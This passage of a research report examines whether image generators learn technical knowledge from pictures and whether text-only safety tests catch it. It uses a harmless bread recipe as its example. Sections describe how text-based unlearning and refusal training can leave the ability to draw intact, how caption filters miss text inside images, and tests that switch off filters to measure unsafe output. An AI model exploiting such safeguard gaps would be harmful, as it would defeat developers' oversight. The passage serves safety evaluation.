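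Most of the writing in training images is short. Lin and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the images in LAION-2B, or 40 million, contain more than 100 separate words. Fan and colleagues classified 1.3% of MetaCLIP, about 26 million images, as containing charts, tables or documents. Neither count separates scanned pages from slides, or gives the number of images that show labelled diagrams, laboratory apparatus or hazardous subjects.

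To remove hazardous material, a developer might search the captions for a list of worrying terms. Lin and colleagues' counts give some idea of how much such a filter could miss. Of the 1.08 billion images with text, about 664 million share at least one exact word with their caption, and the other 420 million, or 39%, share none. The paper's introduction puts the share of captions with a matching word at over 90%, which doesn't fit its own table. The filter could still catch some of the 420 million, because a caption can name the subject without repeating a word from the picture, and the detection software misspells some words. It could also miss images that do share a word with their caption, if that word is only "figure" or "step".

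Filters designed for other purposes also change how much text remains in the training data. LAION kept an image and its caption only if CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match captions, scored the pair highly enough. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas painting over similar areas chosen at random lowered it only to 0.326. The CLIP filter is therefore more likely to keep pictures whose captions repeat the text in them. *T-MARS* (2023) proposes masking the text, scoring the pair again, and discarding it if the rest of the image doesn't match the caption. This would remove many well-captioned scans of pages. The method is meant to improve visual recognition, but it would also reduce the amount of text a model could learn from.

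The obvious remedy is to check the writing in the images as well as the captions. Reading the 26 million charts, tables and documents in MetaCLIP would take less than a day at the speed Wei and colleagues report. Web images are messier than PDF pages, so the work would probably take longer, but it is unlikely to be too much for a company that trains image generators.

### A page compared with its caption

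Suppose a web collection contains a scanned page from a baking manual, captioned "Scanned page from an old baking manual, white bread recipe". The caption has 10 words. If the page has 950 text tokens, it has about 710 words, by the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per English token.

At 640 × 640 pixels, DeepSeek-OCR read pages of this length with 96.8% accuracy. If that is the share of words it gets right, it would recover about 690 words, 69 times as many as the caption contains. At 512 × 512, accuracy was 85.9%, which gives about 610 words. A filter that checks only the caption would examine less than 2% of the readable text. Machine-written captions can include more of that text, and the longest that Tencent used for HunyuanImage 3.0 could hold the entire page if the captioning system copied it out.

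Low resolution can also prevent a model from learning the text on a page, by making it unreadable. Fan and colleagues trained most of their models on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, the manual page has about 70 pixels per word, or a square of roughly 8 × 8 pixels, compared with more than 700 pixels per word for PIXEL. A model trained at 224 × 224 could learn from a headline or a road sign, but the recipe would blur into grey stripes.

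Even at 640 × 640, about 20 words would be wrong. Errors in words like "the" and "and" would hardly matter, but the white bread recipe depends on seven numbers. Context helps least with numbers, so they may well be wrong more often than the average word.

### What pictures carry and what they leave out

A picture of a page of text can contain anything an author can write down. Other kinds of pictures are more limited, as versions of the bread recipe show.

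| Picture | What it can carry | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned page | Quantities, steps, reasons and warnings | Little, if the writing is legible |
| Slide or infographic | Main quantities and order of steps | Why the steps matter, what to change in a cold kitchen |
| Labelled diagram of an oven | Names and positions of the parts | Settings and sequence |
| Screenshot of an oven's control app | Settings at one moment | What came before, and why someone chose them |
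| Photograph of a mixer or a loaf | Shape, colour, texture and scale | Quantities, times and causes of failure |

The sorting is inferred from the example, not measured. A photograph can show a dense loaf far better than a paragraph can, but it doesn't show whether the yeast was dead or the dough had too little time to rise. A model might learn some causes by comparing photographs of thousands of loaves, but only if captions or labels recorded what the bakers did. A model that learned from photographs alone would therefore be weakest at diagnosing failures, which is the skill that laboratory troubleshooting tests measure.

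This partly supports the different-risk view, except for pictures of text. Learning from those pictures is limited by their resolution, their share of the training data, and whether training rewards the model for learning what the text means.

### What researchers have shown at scale

Web image collections contain plenty of text. If 40 million pictures in LAION-2B have more than 100 words each, they contain at least 4 billion words, more than the 3.1 billion from which PIXEL learned English. But PIXEL's training text was in reading order, in clean type and at a legible size, and its training task was to fill in missing words. An image generator is trained on advertisements and book covers mixed with a far larger number of photographs, and most of what it has to predict is not writing.

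Fan and colleagues came closest to testing image-only learning on real web pictures at scale. They trained encoders of up to 7 billion parameters without captions, mainly by teaching them to represent different views of the same picture similarly. In one experiment, they trained one 2-billion-parameter encoder on all the images in MetaCLIP and another on only the 1.3% that contain charts, tables or documents, showing each 2 billion examples in total. They then connected each encoder to Llama 3, a text-trained language model, and tested the combined model with questions about images.

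The document-trained encoder scored 40.4 on questions that require reading text and charts, compared with 26.8 for the encoder trained on everything and 36.1 for a version of CLIP trained on all the images with their captions. So image-only training can teach a model to recognize writing, and the choice of images matters a great deal. On questions that require knowledge, the document-trained encoder gained only 0.2 points. An encoder trained on every image containing text, which was more than half of the collection, gained 4.6 points.

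These knowledge scores are poor evidence for or against the idea that models can learn facts from images. Llama 3 could have supplied facts it learned from text, and the encoder was given the relevant image during the test. Most full pages in the training set would also have been illegible at 224 × 224 pixels. To test whether a model can learn facts from images, researchers would have to train it on legible pages about a harmless subject, keep the same facts out of its training text, and then question it without an image.

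Developers who want the contents of scanned books can use a simpler method, which is to convert the pages to text and train on that. This method already works on millions of pages a day. A language model trained this way can later serve as an image generator's text encoder, even if the generator never trained on a scanned page.

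## Whether knowledge crosses between images and words

A model that learns an oven temperature from pictures of recipes may be unable to state it in writing, and one that learns it from a cookbook may be unable to put it on a poster. Researchers have tested both directions with harmless facts, most of them invented, such as the jersey number of a fictional player. A model can't have learned an invented fact before the experiment, so a score well above chance must come from the researchers' training. Some facts transfer in each direction, but there are many that models can give correctly in one form and not at all in the other.

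### Learning names from photographs

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3, an open vision-language model from Google, to recognise 100 invented people. The training data included 100 machine-made photographs and 100 machine-written descriptions of each person. One copy of the model trained only on the photographs and another only on the descriptions, and both had to name the person. The researchers then tested both copies on a new photograph and a new description of each person.

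Each copy named everyone correctly when tested in the form it had trained on. The photograph-trained copy also named 62–68% of the people from a written description, while the description-trained copy named 35–36% from a photograph. These ranges cover several runs, in which the models also learned a favourite number for each person. Random guessing among 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so a good deal of knowledge crossed in both directions, with nearly twice as much crossing from images to words as from words to images.

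Larger models didn't close the gap. Wen and colleagues compared versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger ones recognised more people in both forms, but the share that crossed over hardly changed. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned from the other kind of data made no significant difference either. Extra training on captioned photographs of similar invented people did help, but captioned everyday photographs from a standard collection did not. If this holds in other fields, captioned pictures of laboratory work would help laboratory knowledge cross, while captioned everyday photographs would do little, however many were used.

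The favourite-number experiment tested whether a model could chain two facts. One copy learned to give the name from a photograph and the number from a name, both almost perfectly. When asked for the number directly from a new photograph, it was right 65% of the time. The equivalent copy trained on descriptions was right only 11% of the time when given a new description. Another copy learned to give both the name and the number from a photograph, and made no mistakes on either. When given only the name, it produced the right number 7% of the time. Written questions usually start from a name, so a written test would have missed almost all the numbers this copy had learned.

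Wen and colleagues also printed each person's number on the training photographs but trained the model only to give the person's name. They then compared the model's error on photographs with the right number and on photographs with somebody else's. After 100 passes through the data, this identified the right number about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking the model for the number directly almost never worked. The model had retained some information about the numbers even though its task never required reading them, but too weakly for a user to retrieve it.

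### Pictures that a model can draw but not describe

Gemma-3 only answers in text. For models that generate pictures, the evidence on transfer into text is much worse. Aerni and colleagues use the term modal aphasia for the gap they found between ChatGPT-5's drawings and its descriptions of film posters. ("Aphasia" is the medical term for an inability to produce or understand language.)

The researchers asked the model to draw each of nine posters from memory and, in a separate conversation, to describe it. Claude Opus 4.1 compiled a checklist for each poster and graded both versions against it, and the researchers verified the checklists and grades by hand. The pictures failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions about 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, the picture met 16 of 17 requirements and the description met 10. The description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added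 four characters who aren't on the poster.

The checklists include a check for each invented detail the grader noticed, almost all of them in the descriptions, but leaving these checks out hardly changes the comparison. In the grading run for which Aerni and colleagues published counts, the descriptions failed 43 of the remaining 122 checks and the pictures failed six. The choice of material is a more serious limitation. The researchers picked posters that ChatGPT-5 had memorised well, kept the most accurate picture when it offered several, and left out Google's and xAI's models because those couldn't reproduce any of the posters, so the experiment shows how large the gap can get but not how common it is.

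To control what the models had learned, Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on 600 portraits of invented people, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. When given a name, both models drew faces that mostly had the right features. They were right about a third as often on multiple-choice questions about the same features, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

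The researchers had trained only the language model inside each system and frozen everything else, so whatever the systems learned about the faces was in the language model's weights. Written questions to that model still couldn't retrieve it. This is a problem for the inheritance view and its reliance on text tests.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that models get faces right simply by reproducing memorised pictures, without learning anything that could be put into words. Aerni and colleagues made 840 simple images and invented a word for each shape, colour, pattern and position. They trained the models on 80% of the combinations, and the models drew the rest accurately, so they had learned what the individual words referred to. Yet Janus-Pro, which put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, scored below the 25% chance level when asked in text what the position words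 meant.

### Facts that appear only in training pictures

The most systematic measurement comes from Li, Hong and colleagues (2026; not the WMDP team), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They invented 350 facts about a fictional world, 50 in each of seven categories, and showed each fact in about 25 pictures. For example, a caption might ask for an image of Arvenbrock's jersey, and only the picture would show that its number is 10. They trained three unified models to generate these pictures, a method they call Knowledge Transfer Probing, and then tested every fact in two ways.

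Textual accessibility is the share of learned facts that a model states correctly in text, with no image supplied. Visual accessibility is the share that it depicts correctly in a generated picture. Both are simple averages over the N facts,

A = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the model gets fact i right and 0 if it doesn't. The results for SenseNova-U1, the strongest of the three models, were as follows.

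| Kind of fact | Drawn correctly (%) | Stated correctly in text (%) | Random guessing in text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| Number of objects in a collection | 34 | 32 | 25 |
| Shape of a badge | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| Larger of two countries on a map | 98 | 68 | 50 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number on a jersey | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Title of a book | 78 | 0 | 0 |
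| Average | 61 | 20 | 16 |

The other two models did worse on average. GLM-Omni drew 54% of the facts and stated 15%, and BAGEL drew 31% and stated 9%. Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge crosses directly into text, but their evidence is thin. SenseNova-U1 stated 70 of the 350 facts, about 14 more than guessing would have produced, and nine of those extra answers concern the sizes of countries.

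The gap between drawing and stating is much better established, even though parts of the test favoured drawing. The drawing prompts came from the training data, while the written questions were new to the models. A drawn book title could contain up to three wrong characters and still count as correct, whereas a written one had to match apart from capitals and punctuation. That leniency can't explain the gap for jersey numbers, which was the widest, because they had to match exactly in both tests.

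The oven temperature on a bread infographic, like a jersey number, is a number written inside a picture. If these results carry over, a generator trained on enough such infographics might print 220 °C on a poster but be unable to give the temperature when asked in writing.

Li and colleagues then tried to help the models state in text the facts they had been shown in pictures. They trained the models on written questions and answers about half of the facts and tested them on the other half, which had only 25 facts per category, so a single fact moves a category's score by four points. SenseNova-U1's average rose to 28% and BAGEL's to 15%, while GLM-Omni's fell to 13%. Adding examples in which the model generates a picture, describes it and then answers worked better, especially for GLM-Omni, which reached 27%. When the researchers stopped rewarding GLM-Omni for the pictures in those examples,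 its average dropped to 14%, so generating the pictures seems to have helped. Under both kinds of training, however, none of the three models stated any jersey number or book title from the half used for testing.

The models had still learned some of those jersey numbers. When Li and colleagues let the models draw a picture and use it to work out the answer, GLM-Omni gave 36% of the numbers correctly, SenseNova-U1 20% and BAGEL 4%. Book titles stayed at 0% even with the drawing step. Aerni and colleagues had tried a weaker version with ChatGPT-5, telling it to visualise each poster before describing it, but this didn't help. ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate an image as part of its reasoning, which may explain the different result.

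A model's written answers give some indication of what it can draw. After the training on written questions, SenseNova-U1 stated 46% of the facts that it drew correctly, compared with 5% of those that it drew wrongly. Part of this gap comes from easy categories, such as the sizes of countries, in which it did well at both tasks. But its written answers still missed more than half of the facts that it drew correctly. A text quiz can therefore miss much of what a generator can draw, which is a reason to require answers inside a picture, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5.

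### Why recognition training transfers better

Gemma-3 transferred about two-thirds of the names from photographs to descriptions, while the image generators did little better than chance. The most likely reason is the difference between what the models had to produce in training. Training a model to recognise pictures adjusts it to increase

p(words | picture)

the probability of the right words given a picture. Training it to generate pictures increases

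p(picture | words)

instead. A written quiz needs the right words in response to other words. Recognition training at least gives the model practice in answering in words, and the model then only has to accept a description in place of a photograph. Generation training doesn't involve an answer in words at all. The model learns to turn "Arvenbrock's jersey" into pixels that form a 10, and nothing rewards it for writing "10".

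The form of the question probably matters too. Wen and colleagues supplied a full description and asked for a name, while Li and colleagues supplied a name and asked for a detail. Gemma-3 scored 7% when it was given a name and asked for a number it had learned only from photographs, so recognition training doesn't guarantee good transfer to every kind of written question.

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Meta, examined recognition and generation separately within the same models. They used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time, such as the colour yellow, from the training examples for either recognition or generation. If a model could still handle yellow in the task whose examples lacked it, it must have learned the colour from the other task.

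Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. A model trained to answer questions about yellow objects, but never to draw them, could not draw one on request, and a model trained only to draw them could not answer questions about them. For sizes, spatial relations and counts, recognition training made drawing somewhat better, but training to draw barely improved recognition, apart from a small gain in counting.

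But generation training did help the models learn later. Han and colleagues trained the models further with the missing colour or shape restored. Models that had previously drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the concept. As with PIXEL, a quick test could therefore underestimate what a model would be able to do after modest further training. However, a colour is much simpler than a recipe, and nobody in these studies ran this test with a procedure.

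### From words to pictures

The opposite question is whether facts from a model's text training appear in the pictures it draws. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* tested this with UniSandbox, a set of experiments that includes ten invented characters. For each character, the researchers wrote 40 questions and answers about details such as hair colour and favourite fruit, and trained the language side of a model on them. They accepted a training run only if the model then answered every written question about the character's details correctly. They then asked the model to draw the character, the character's favourite fruit or flower, or whichever character matched a given set of details.

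Very little of the knowledge appeared in the pictures. Blip3o got 16% of them right, Qwen-Image 8%, BAGEL 6% and Janus-Pro 4%. These percentages are consistent with 50 pictures per model, in which case Blip3o would have got only four more right than Qwen-Image. Blip3o passes information to its image generator through a series of learned queries. When the researchers decoded these queries, words for the requested fruit became more probable towards the end of the series. This suggests that Blip3o partly retrieved the answer internally, though usually not well enough to draw it.

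When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its overall score rose from 6% to 44%, and its score on requests that started from a character's name rose from 10% to 63%. When asked directly for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit, BAGEL usually failed to connect the name to strawberries. Once it had written that the fruit was strawberries, it only needed to draw them. Even with written reasoning, it scored only 15% on requests that required working backwards from details to the right character.

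Written reasoning had the same effect on puzzles. On tasks with sums and symbols, such as drawing as many erasers as 3 − 2, BAGEL averaged 3% when it drew immediately and 51% when it reasoned in text first. The researchers could also train some of the benefit into the model. They collected pictures from the reasoning mode that BAGEL had judged correct, discarded the reasoning, and trained BAGEL on the prompts and pictures. On one-step sums, its score without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%.

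The score with reasoning is more relevant for products like ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose thinking mode runs a reasoning step before generating the picture, and for any system in which a language model rewrites the user's request. A test with these features switched off would underestimate how much text knowledge the finished product can put into a picture.

UniSandbox may also underestimate transfer because its models learned the new facts late, in a short round of text training. Han and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on a mixture of images and text. They kept the image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Adding more text improved scores on all four groups of image-understanding tests and made generated pictures match their prompts better. It also reduced the models' error when they generated pictures without a prompt.

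Image-generation data had no comparable effect in return. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of it made no clear difference to language ability and very little difference to image understanding. When Han and colleagues compared training mixtures with 70% text, the best image-generation scores came from one with 25% image-understanding data and 5% image-generation data. With total training fixed at a trillion tokens, models that trained longer on text alone before training on images did worse at nearly all visual tasks.

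These scores measure general abilities, such as drawing the right number of objects, so they don't show that any particular fact crossed between words and images. They do support one part of the inheritance view, that much of an image generator's ability comes from language.

### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

Training works the same way on a hazardous quantity as on a jersey number, so there is no reason to expect the gap between what a model can draw and what it can state to disappear when the subject is dangerous. The gap may, however, be larger or smaller.

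The invented facts appeared only in pictures, but people mostly write science down, often on the same page as the figure. A model that learned something from a scientific diagram has probably also encountered it in text. Film posters are nearly the opposite, because websites often show a film's title next to its poster but rarely describe the poster in prose. Aerni and colleagues expect modal aphasia to be strongest for material like this. In baking, it should affect a model's knowledge of how properly kneaded dough looks more than its knowledge of the oven temperature. For technical facts that are common in text, a written test may well reveal most of what the generator could draw, as the inheritance view assumes.

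Li and colleagues also used training data that presented each fact in about 25 pictures and contained little else, whereas a given hazardous diagram might be very rare in data collected from the web.

A procedure is also harder to convey than a single fact. Suppose a generator drew each of the seven numbers in the white bread recipe correctly 88% of the time, which is SenseNova-U1's score for jersey numbers. If the errors were independent, it would get all seven right about 41% of the time (0.88⁷). Most pictures in the experiments required the models to depict only one new fact, so even high visual scores don't show that they could produce a correct set of instructions.

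The open models in these experiments are smaller than the leading commercial systems. ChatGPT-5, the only commercial system tested, had a large gap in 2025, and its successors may have a smaller one. Gemma-3 did not improve between 4 and 27 billion parameters, which is weak evidence that size alone won't remove the gap.

### Removing knowledge in one modality

Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model by unlearning, which means adjusting its weights so that it no longer reproduces the knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. They usually do this with text, so the knowledge may still be accessible through images.

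Wen and colleagues tested this by retraining Gemma-3 to give their invented people different names. When they retrained it on the same form, photographs or descriptions, from which it had learned the original names, its accuracy on both forms fell by similar amounts. When they used the other form, accuracy fell unevenly. A copy that had learned the names from photographs and was then retrained on descriptions lost accuracy mainly on descriptions, and could still identify most of the people it had previously recognised from photographs.

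Invented names that a model learned recently may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, therefore used 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that their models already recognised from both names and pictures. They wrote nearly 12,000 questions in matching pairs. For example, one question might ask where Taylor Swift was born, and the other might show a photograph of her and ask where this person was born.

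Of the four unlearning methods they tried, three make correct answers less probable, or less probable than false ones, and the fourth trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Unlearning with text alone carried over poorly to questions with photographs, while unlearning with photographs and text together remained effective on text-only questions. A developer who used only text to remove knowledge and check the result could therefore greatly overestimate how much knowledge they had removed.

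In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found incomplete transfer when they removed harmful content from three vision-language models, but unlearning from images carried over less well than unlearning from text. They note that no multimodal equivalent of WMDP exists. The two studies could disagree about direction because they used different models, or because one team removed factual answers and the other removed harmful responses. A developer can't safely assume either result holds for a new model and would have to test both directions.

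All three teams worked with models that answer in text, so none of them checked whether an image generator could still draw what unlearning was supposed to remove. The closest evidence is from Aerni and colleagues, who trained Janus-Pro in text to refuse requests for one category of picture and found that it could still generate such pictures. Because refusal training is meant to change a model's behaviour, not erase its knowledge, this result is little evidence of how well unlearning would work. It does show that a safeguard applied through text can leave the ability to draw intact, and a developer would need to examine generated pictures to find out whether it had.

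## How accurately image generators state scientific content

An image generator can learn a procedure and still draw it incorrectly, with a missing step, a reversed arrow or an illegible label. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking generators for pictures of harmless science, from school diagrams to journal-style figures. In results from 2025 and 2026, the best generators mostly draw the right objects but get many labels wrong, as well as many of the relations between the objects.

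### How researchers grade a picture

Many different pictures could correctly answer the same request, so most benchmarks list the small parts a correct picture should contain and check for each one. For the bread infographic, these might be a bowl of flour, an arrow from kneading to rising, and "220 °C" next to the oven.

The simplest version is a checklist. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Visualization*, built one called KVBench from more than 30 school textbooks, typically with four to six yes-or-no items per picture. The score is the share of items that the picture satisfies. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, use a stricter rule for their main test, in which a picture passes only if every required item is right. If rᵢ is 1 when item i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the two rules are

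average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

all-or-nothing = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_N

A bread poster with one wrong number out of seven scores 86% under the first rule and zero under the second. The second rule better reflects whether someone could follow the instructions successfully, although it penalizes a trivial error as heavily as a ruinous one.

A knowledge graph also records how the parts relate. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MMMG*, list the things that should appear in each picture and link them with six relations, such as "contains", "causes" and "comes before". OpenAI's o3 model looks for these in the generated picture, and a program counts the edits needed to turn what it found into the reference graph. The score is

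R · (1 − D)

where D is the number of edits, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R is a readability factor. R is 1 for pictures with up to 70 separate regions and falls steadily to 0 at 160, because clutter can fool o3 into finding things that no reader would. The cost is that a perfectly correct infographic with 115 regions loses half its score. o3 also overlooks items in complicated pictures, and the program counts these as missing. Even so, the scores correlated well (0.88) with more than 1,200 expert ratings. None of the six relations expresses an amount, so a wrong oven temperature costs nothing unless the graph lists the temperature as an item of its own.

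A tester can check labels by transcribing the text in the picture and comparing it with a list of correct labels. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, accepts a label if less than 30% of its characters differ from the correct ones. This tolerance makes sense for long names that the transcription might misread slightly, but it works badly for numbers. "22 °C" would count as a match for "220 °C" because only one character in six (17%) differs. A poster whose only label had this error would score 0.95 out of 1 for its text.

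*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), by contrast, scores labels very strictly in its benchmark, FEPBench. A label that deviates at all from the expected text earns nothing. An exact label earns half a point if it is readable and another half if it is attached to the right object. This catches errors such as 22 °C, but could also reject a synonym that scientists would accept.

Most of these methods use a model to check the pictures, and that model also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared their judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human annotators on 480 pictures. It agreed with the annotators on 94.5% of the checklist items but missed about one in five of the errors they had marked. It also marked about 10% fewer whole pictures as failures than they did, so its scores somewhat overstate the image generators' accuracy. When Yu and colleagues reran the judge with the same settings,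 its agreement dropped to 91.7%.

The judge tended to wrongly pass pictures that showed something correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. For example, it might well have passed a poster that gave the oven temperature as 220 °C in one corner and 200 °C in another. Human judgement is an imperfect standard too, since five annotators who labelled a sample of the items agreed unanimously on 83% of them.

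KVBench's judge, Qwen2.5-VL, is noisier and agreed with experts about 80% of the time. It also drafted the checklists, so it could repeat its own errors when grading, though experts reviewed the benchmark. Yu and colleagues report that the automatic grading in WorldGenBench, a 2025 benchmark of cultural and scientific knowledge, had not been validated against human judgement. Gaps of a few points between generators on such tests are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

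### Scores on school and university science

*Science-T2I* (Li, Chai et al., 2025) tests whether generators can infer what a scene should look like. For example, a prompt might ask for an unripe apple without mentioning that it should be green. The 454 test prompts cover physics, chemistry and biology, and a picture gets credit for the science only if it includes everything the prompt described. The following table lists the results with those of the other benchmarks. Scores aren't comparable between rows because each benchmark grades differently.

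| Benchmark | Tasks | Generators tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMG, Luo and colleagues | 4,456 explanatory pictures in ten disciplines, preschool to PhD | 16, including GPT-4o, HiDream-I1, FLUX.1 and BAGEL | GPT-4o: 50.2 out of 100 |
| Science-T2I, Li and colleagues | 454 scenes that depend on a scientific principle | 18, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and BAGEL, but none from OpenAI or Google | FLUX.2 [dev]: 47.8 out of 100 |
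| KVBench, Zhao and colleagues | 150 concepts in each of six school subjects, in English and Chinese | 14, including Gemini 3 Pro Image, GPT-Image, Seedream 4.0 and FLUX.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Image: 51.4% in Chinese; GPT-Image: 41.6% in English |
| FEPBench, *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* | 1,300 figures from Nature Portfolio journals | 9, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 | GPT Image 2: 0.66 out of 1 for required content |
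| KnowVis, Yu and colleagues | 240 points of knowledge in science and human culture | 10, including Nano Banana 2, Seedream 5.0 Lite, FLUX.2 Pro and Midjourney V7 | Nano Banana 2 ranked first |

Biology was the weakest subject in Science-T2I, where no generator scored above 32.5. It was among the strongest in KVBench, where Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 69% in biology and 71% in chemistry when prompted in Chinese. The difference in tasks is the most likely explanation. KVBench uses textbook diagrams, which have standard forms that have probably appeared many times in a generator's training data, whereas Science-T2I uses ordinary scenes in which the generator has to infer how something would look. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of generators. FLUX.2 [dev], which was tested on both benchmarks, scored about 32 in biology on Science-T2I and on the English half of KVBench.

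The language of the prompt had a large effect on scores. In geography, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 63% in Chinese and 14% in English on the same concepts. The model is very unlikely to have learned geography in only one language, so the low English score was probably due more to the prompts, the rendering or the grading than to missing knowledge.

Li and colleagues also reran their test with prompts that stated the outcome, such as "a green apple". Scores rose by about 35 points on average, and one generator, Z-Image, went from 27 to 73. Yu and colleagues made a similar change to their prompts, and the share of pictures that passed rose from 27% to 41%. Many failures on these tests therefore occur because the generator doesn't work out what to draw. A user who has to supply the missing fact learns nothing new from the picture. But a language model inside the product can also supply it, and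 then the user only needs to know what to ask for.

Zhao and colleagues built such a system around Qwen-Image. They first used a language model to expand the short prompt into a detailed description, which raised the score on Chinese prompts from 20% to 36%. They then used a vision-language model to write a checklist, check the picture for mistakes and request corrections, which raised the score to 48%, close to Gemini's 51%. On English prompts, both steps together raised the score only from 26% to 30%.

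Luo and colleagues sorted their prompts by level of education. GPT-4o scored 65 on preschool material, about 52 from primary through high school, and 39 at PhD level. The decline may reflect both harder knowledge and the greater amount of content the PhD pictures had to contain. Their graphs averaged 8.5 items and 7.9 relations, compared with 5.9 and 4.1 for preschool. GPT-4o's image generator dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but these figures are still useful for showing how scores change with education level.

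### Labels are the weakest part

FEPBench comes closest to professional scientific drawing. Specialists with PhDs wrote its prompts based on published figures in materials science, earth science and life science. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* gives a separate score for the content each prompt required.

| Required content | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro | FLUX.2 [dev] | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
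| Layout | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Objects | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Relations between objects | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Text | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

GPT Image 2 had the highest text score of all nine generators. Its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5, scored 0.36 for text and 0.71 for layout, so GPT Image 2 is much better at arranging a figure but only slightly better at labeling it. The generators also added a lot of text. About half of the text items in GPT Image 2's figures matched neither the prompt nor the published original. Some of these may have been misspellings of required labels or harmless extras, but a reader who didn't know the subject would struggle to tell which ones to trust.

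KnowVis points to the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that generators drew the relevant objects better than relations, labels, formulas and arrows. The researchers work for the maker of Kling Image 3.0 Omni, which came ninth of the ten generators, so they can't have tilted the ranking far in their employer's favour. The AI model that judged the images and the winning generator, Nano Banana 2, are both from Google, but the same three generators came top when OpenAI's GPT 5.5 was the judge.

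Chen tested image generators in a small pilot of SciDraw-Bench, with eight tasks and 16 pictures per system. Text was again the lowest score for SciDraw AI, a scientific illustration platform, at 0.74 compared with 0.98 on each of the other measures. Two general-purpose generators, Qwen-Image and Ideogram v3, scored about 0.6 for text. Chen had not yet checked the automatic scores against human ratings, and the benchmark shares the SciDraw name with the top-scoring platform, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

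Google DeepMind rated infographics from Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) as more accurate when the model used thinking and web search than when it didn't. These ratings come from comparing pictures with one another, so they don't measure how often an infographic is right. A version that printed the wrong oven temperature on 60% of its posters could still be rated above one that did so on 70%. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that the generator struggles with small text and long paragraphs, which is more informative because a detailed written procedure would need both.

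### Diffusion models and generators built on language models

The benchmarks give only patchy evidence that generators built on a language model draw science more accurately than diffusion models, even though more language data can improve image generation. In MMMG, by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o beat every other model by a wide margin, but the other models that combine language and images did badly. SEED-X scored 18, BAGEL 15 and Emu-3 6, while the diffusion models HiDream-I1 and FLUX.1 [pro] scored 28 and 27. HiDream-I1 takes its text features from a Llama language model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a language model.

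A generator's model family is a poor predictor of its accuracy. HunyuanImage 3.0, which was developed from a large language model, had the lowest text score in FEPBench but came fourth in KnowVis, three places above the diffusion model FLUX.2 Pro.

Luo and colleagues did find reasoning useful. They trained FLUX.1 [dev] on 16,000 examples made by GPT-4o and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, reason about each request before the image model drew the picture. The score rose from 19 to 34. Writing a longer prompt without the new training lowered the score slightly. The gain could have come from the reasoning, the training or both.

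Better language understanding also changes what a generator produces when somebody asks for something harmful. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models with five generators built on language models: BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. The researchers switched off all external filters, gave each generator 1,184 prompts for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political content, and used an automated moderation service to label the pictures. On one set of longer, more descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models produced unsafe pictures 20% and 28% of the time, compared with 30% to 61% for the other five.

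Part of the difference came from the diffusion models' failure to interpret the prompts correctly. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts with complicated wording and counted the pictures that were garbled or showed only fragments of text. The two diffusion models produced such pictures 80% and 66% of the time, and the moderation service labelled nearly all of them safe. The rates barely changed when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, so the unsafe words were not the cause. For the generators built on language models, the rate never exceeded 6%. When the researchers translated one set of prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models' unsafe rate fell to zero because their pictures were garbled or unrelated to the request.

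A low rate of harmful pictures can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability, and this protection disappears when a developer installs a better text encoder. The same applies to the inaccuracy that reassured OpenAI about DALL·E 3 in 2023. But the experiment covers only part of the problem for biology and chemistry, because a violent picture can be harmful without being accurate, while a technical diagram also has to be correct. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the two diffusion models came from one family and differed from the others in more than how they process language.

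### Twelve steps in one picture

Suppose a generator draws a bread infographic with 12 labelled steps and gets each one right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole infographic is right is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

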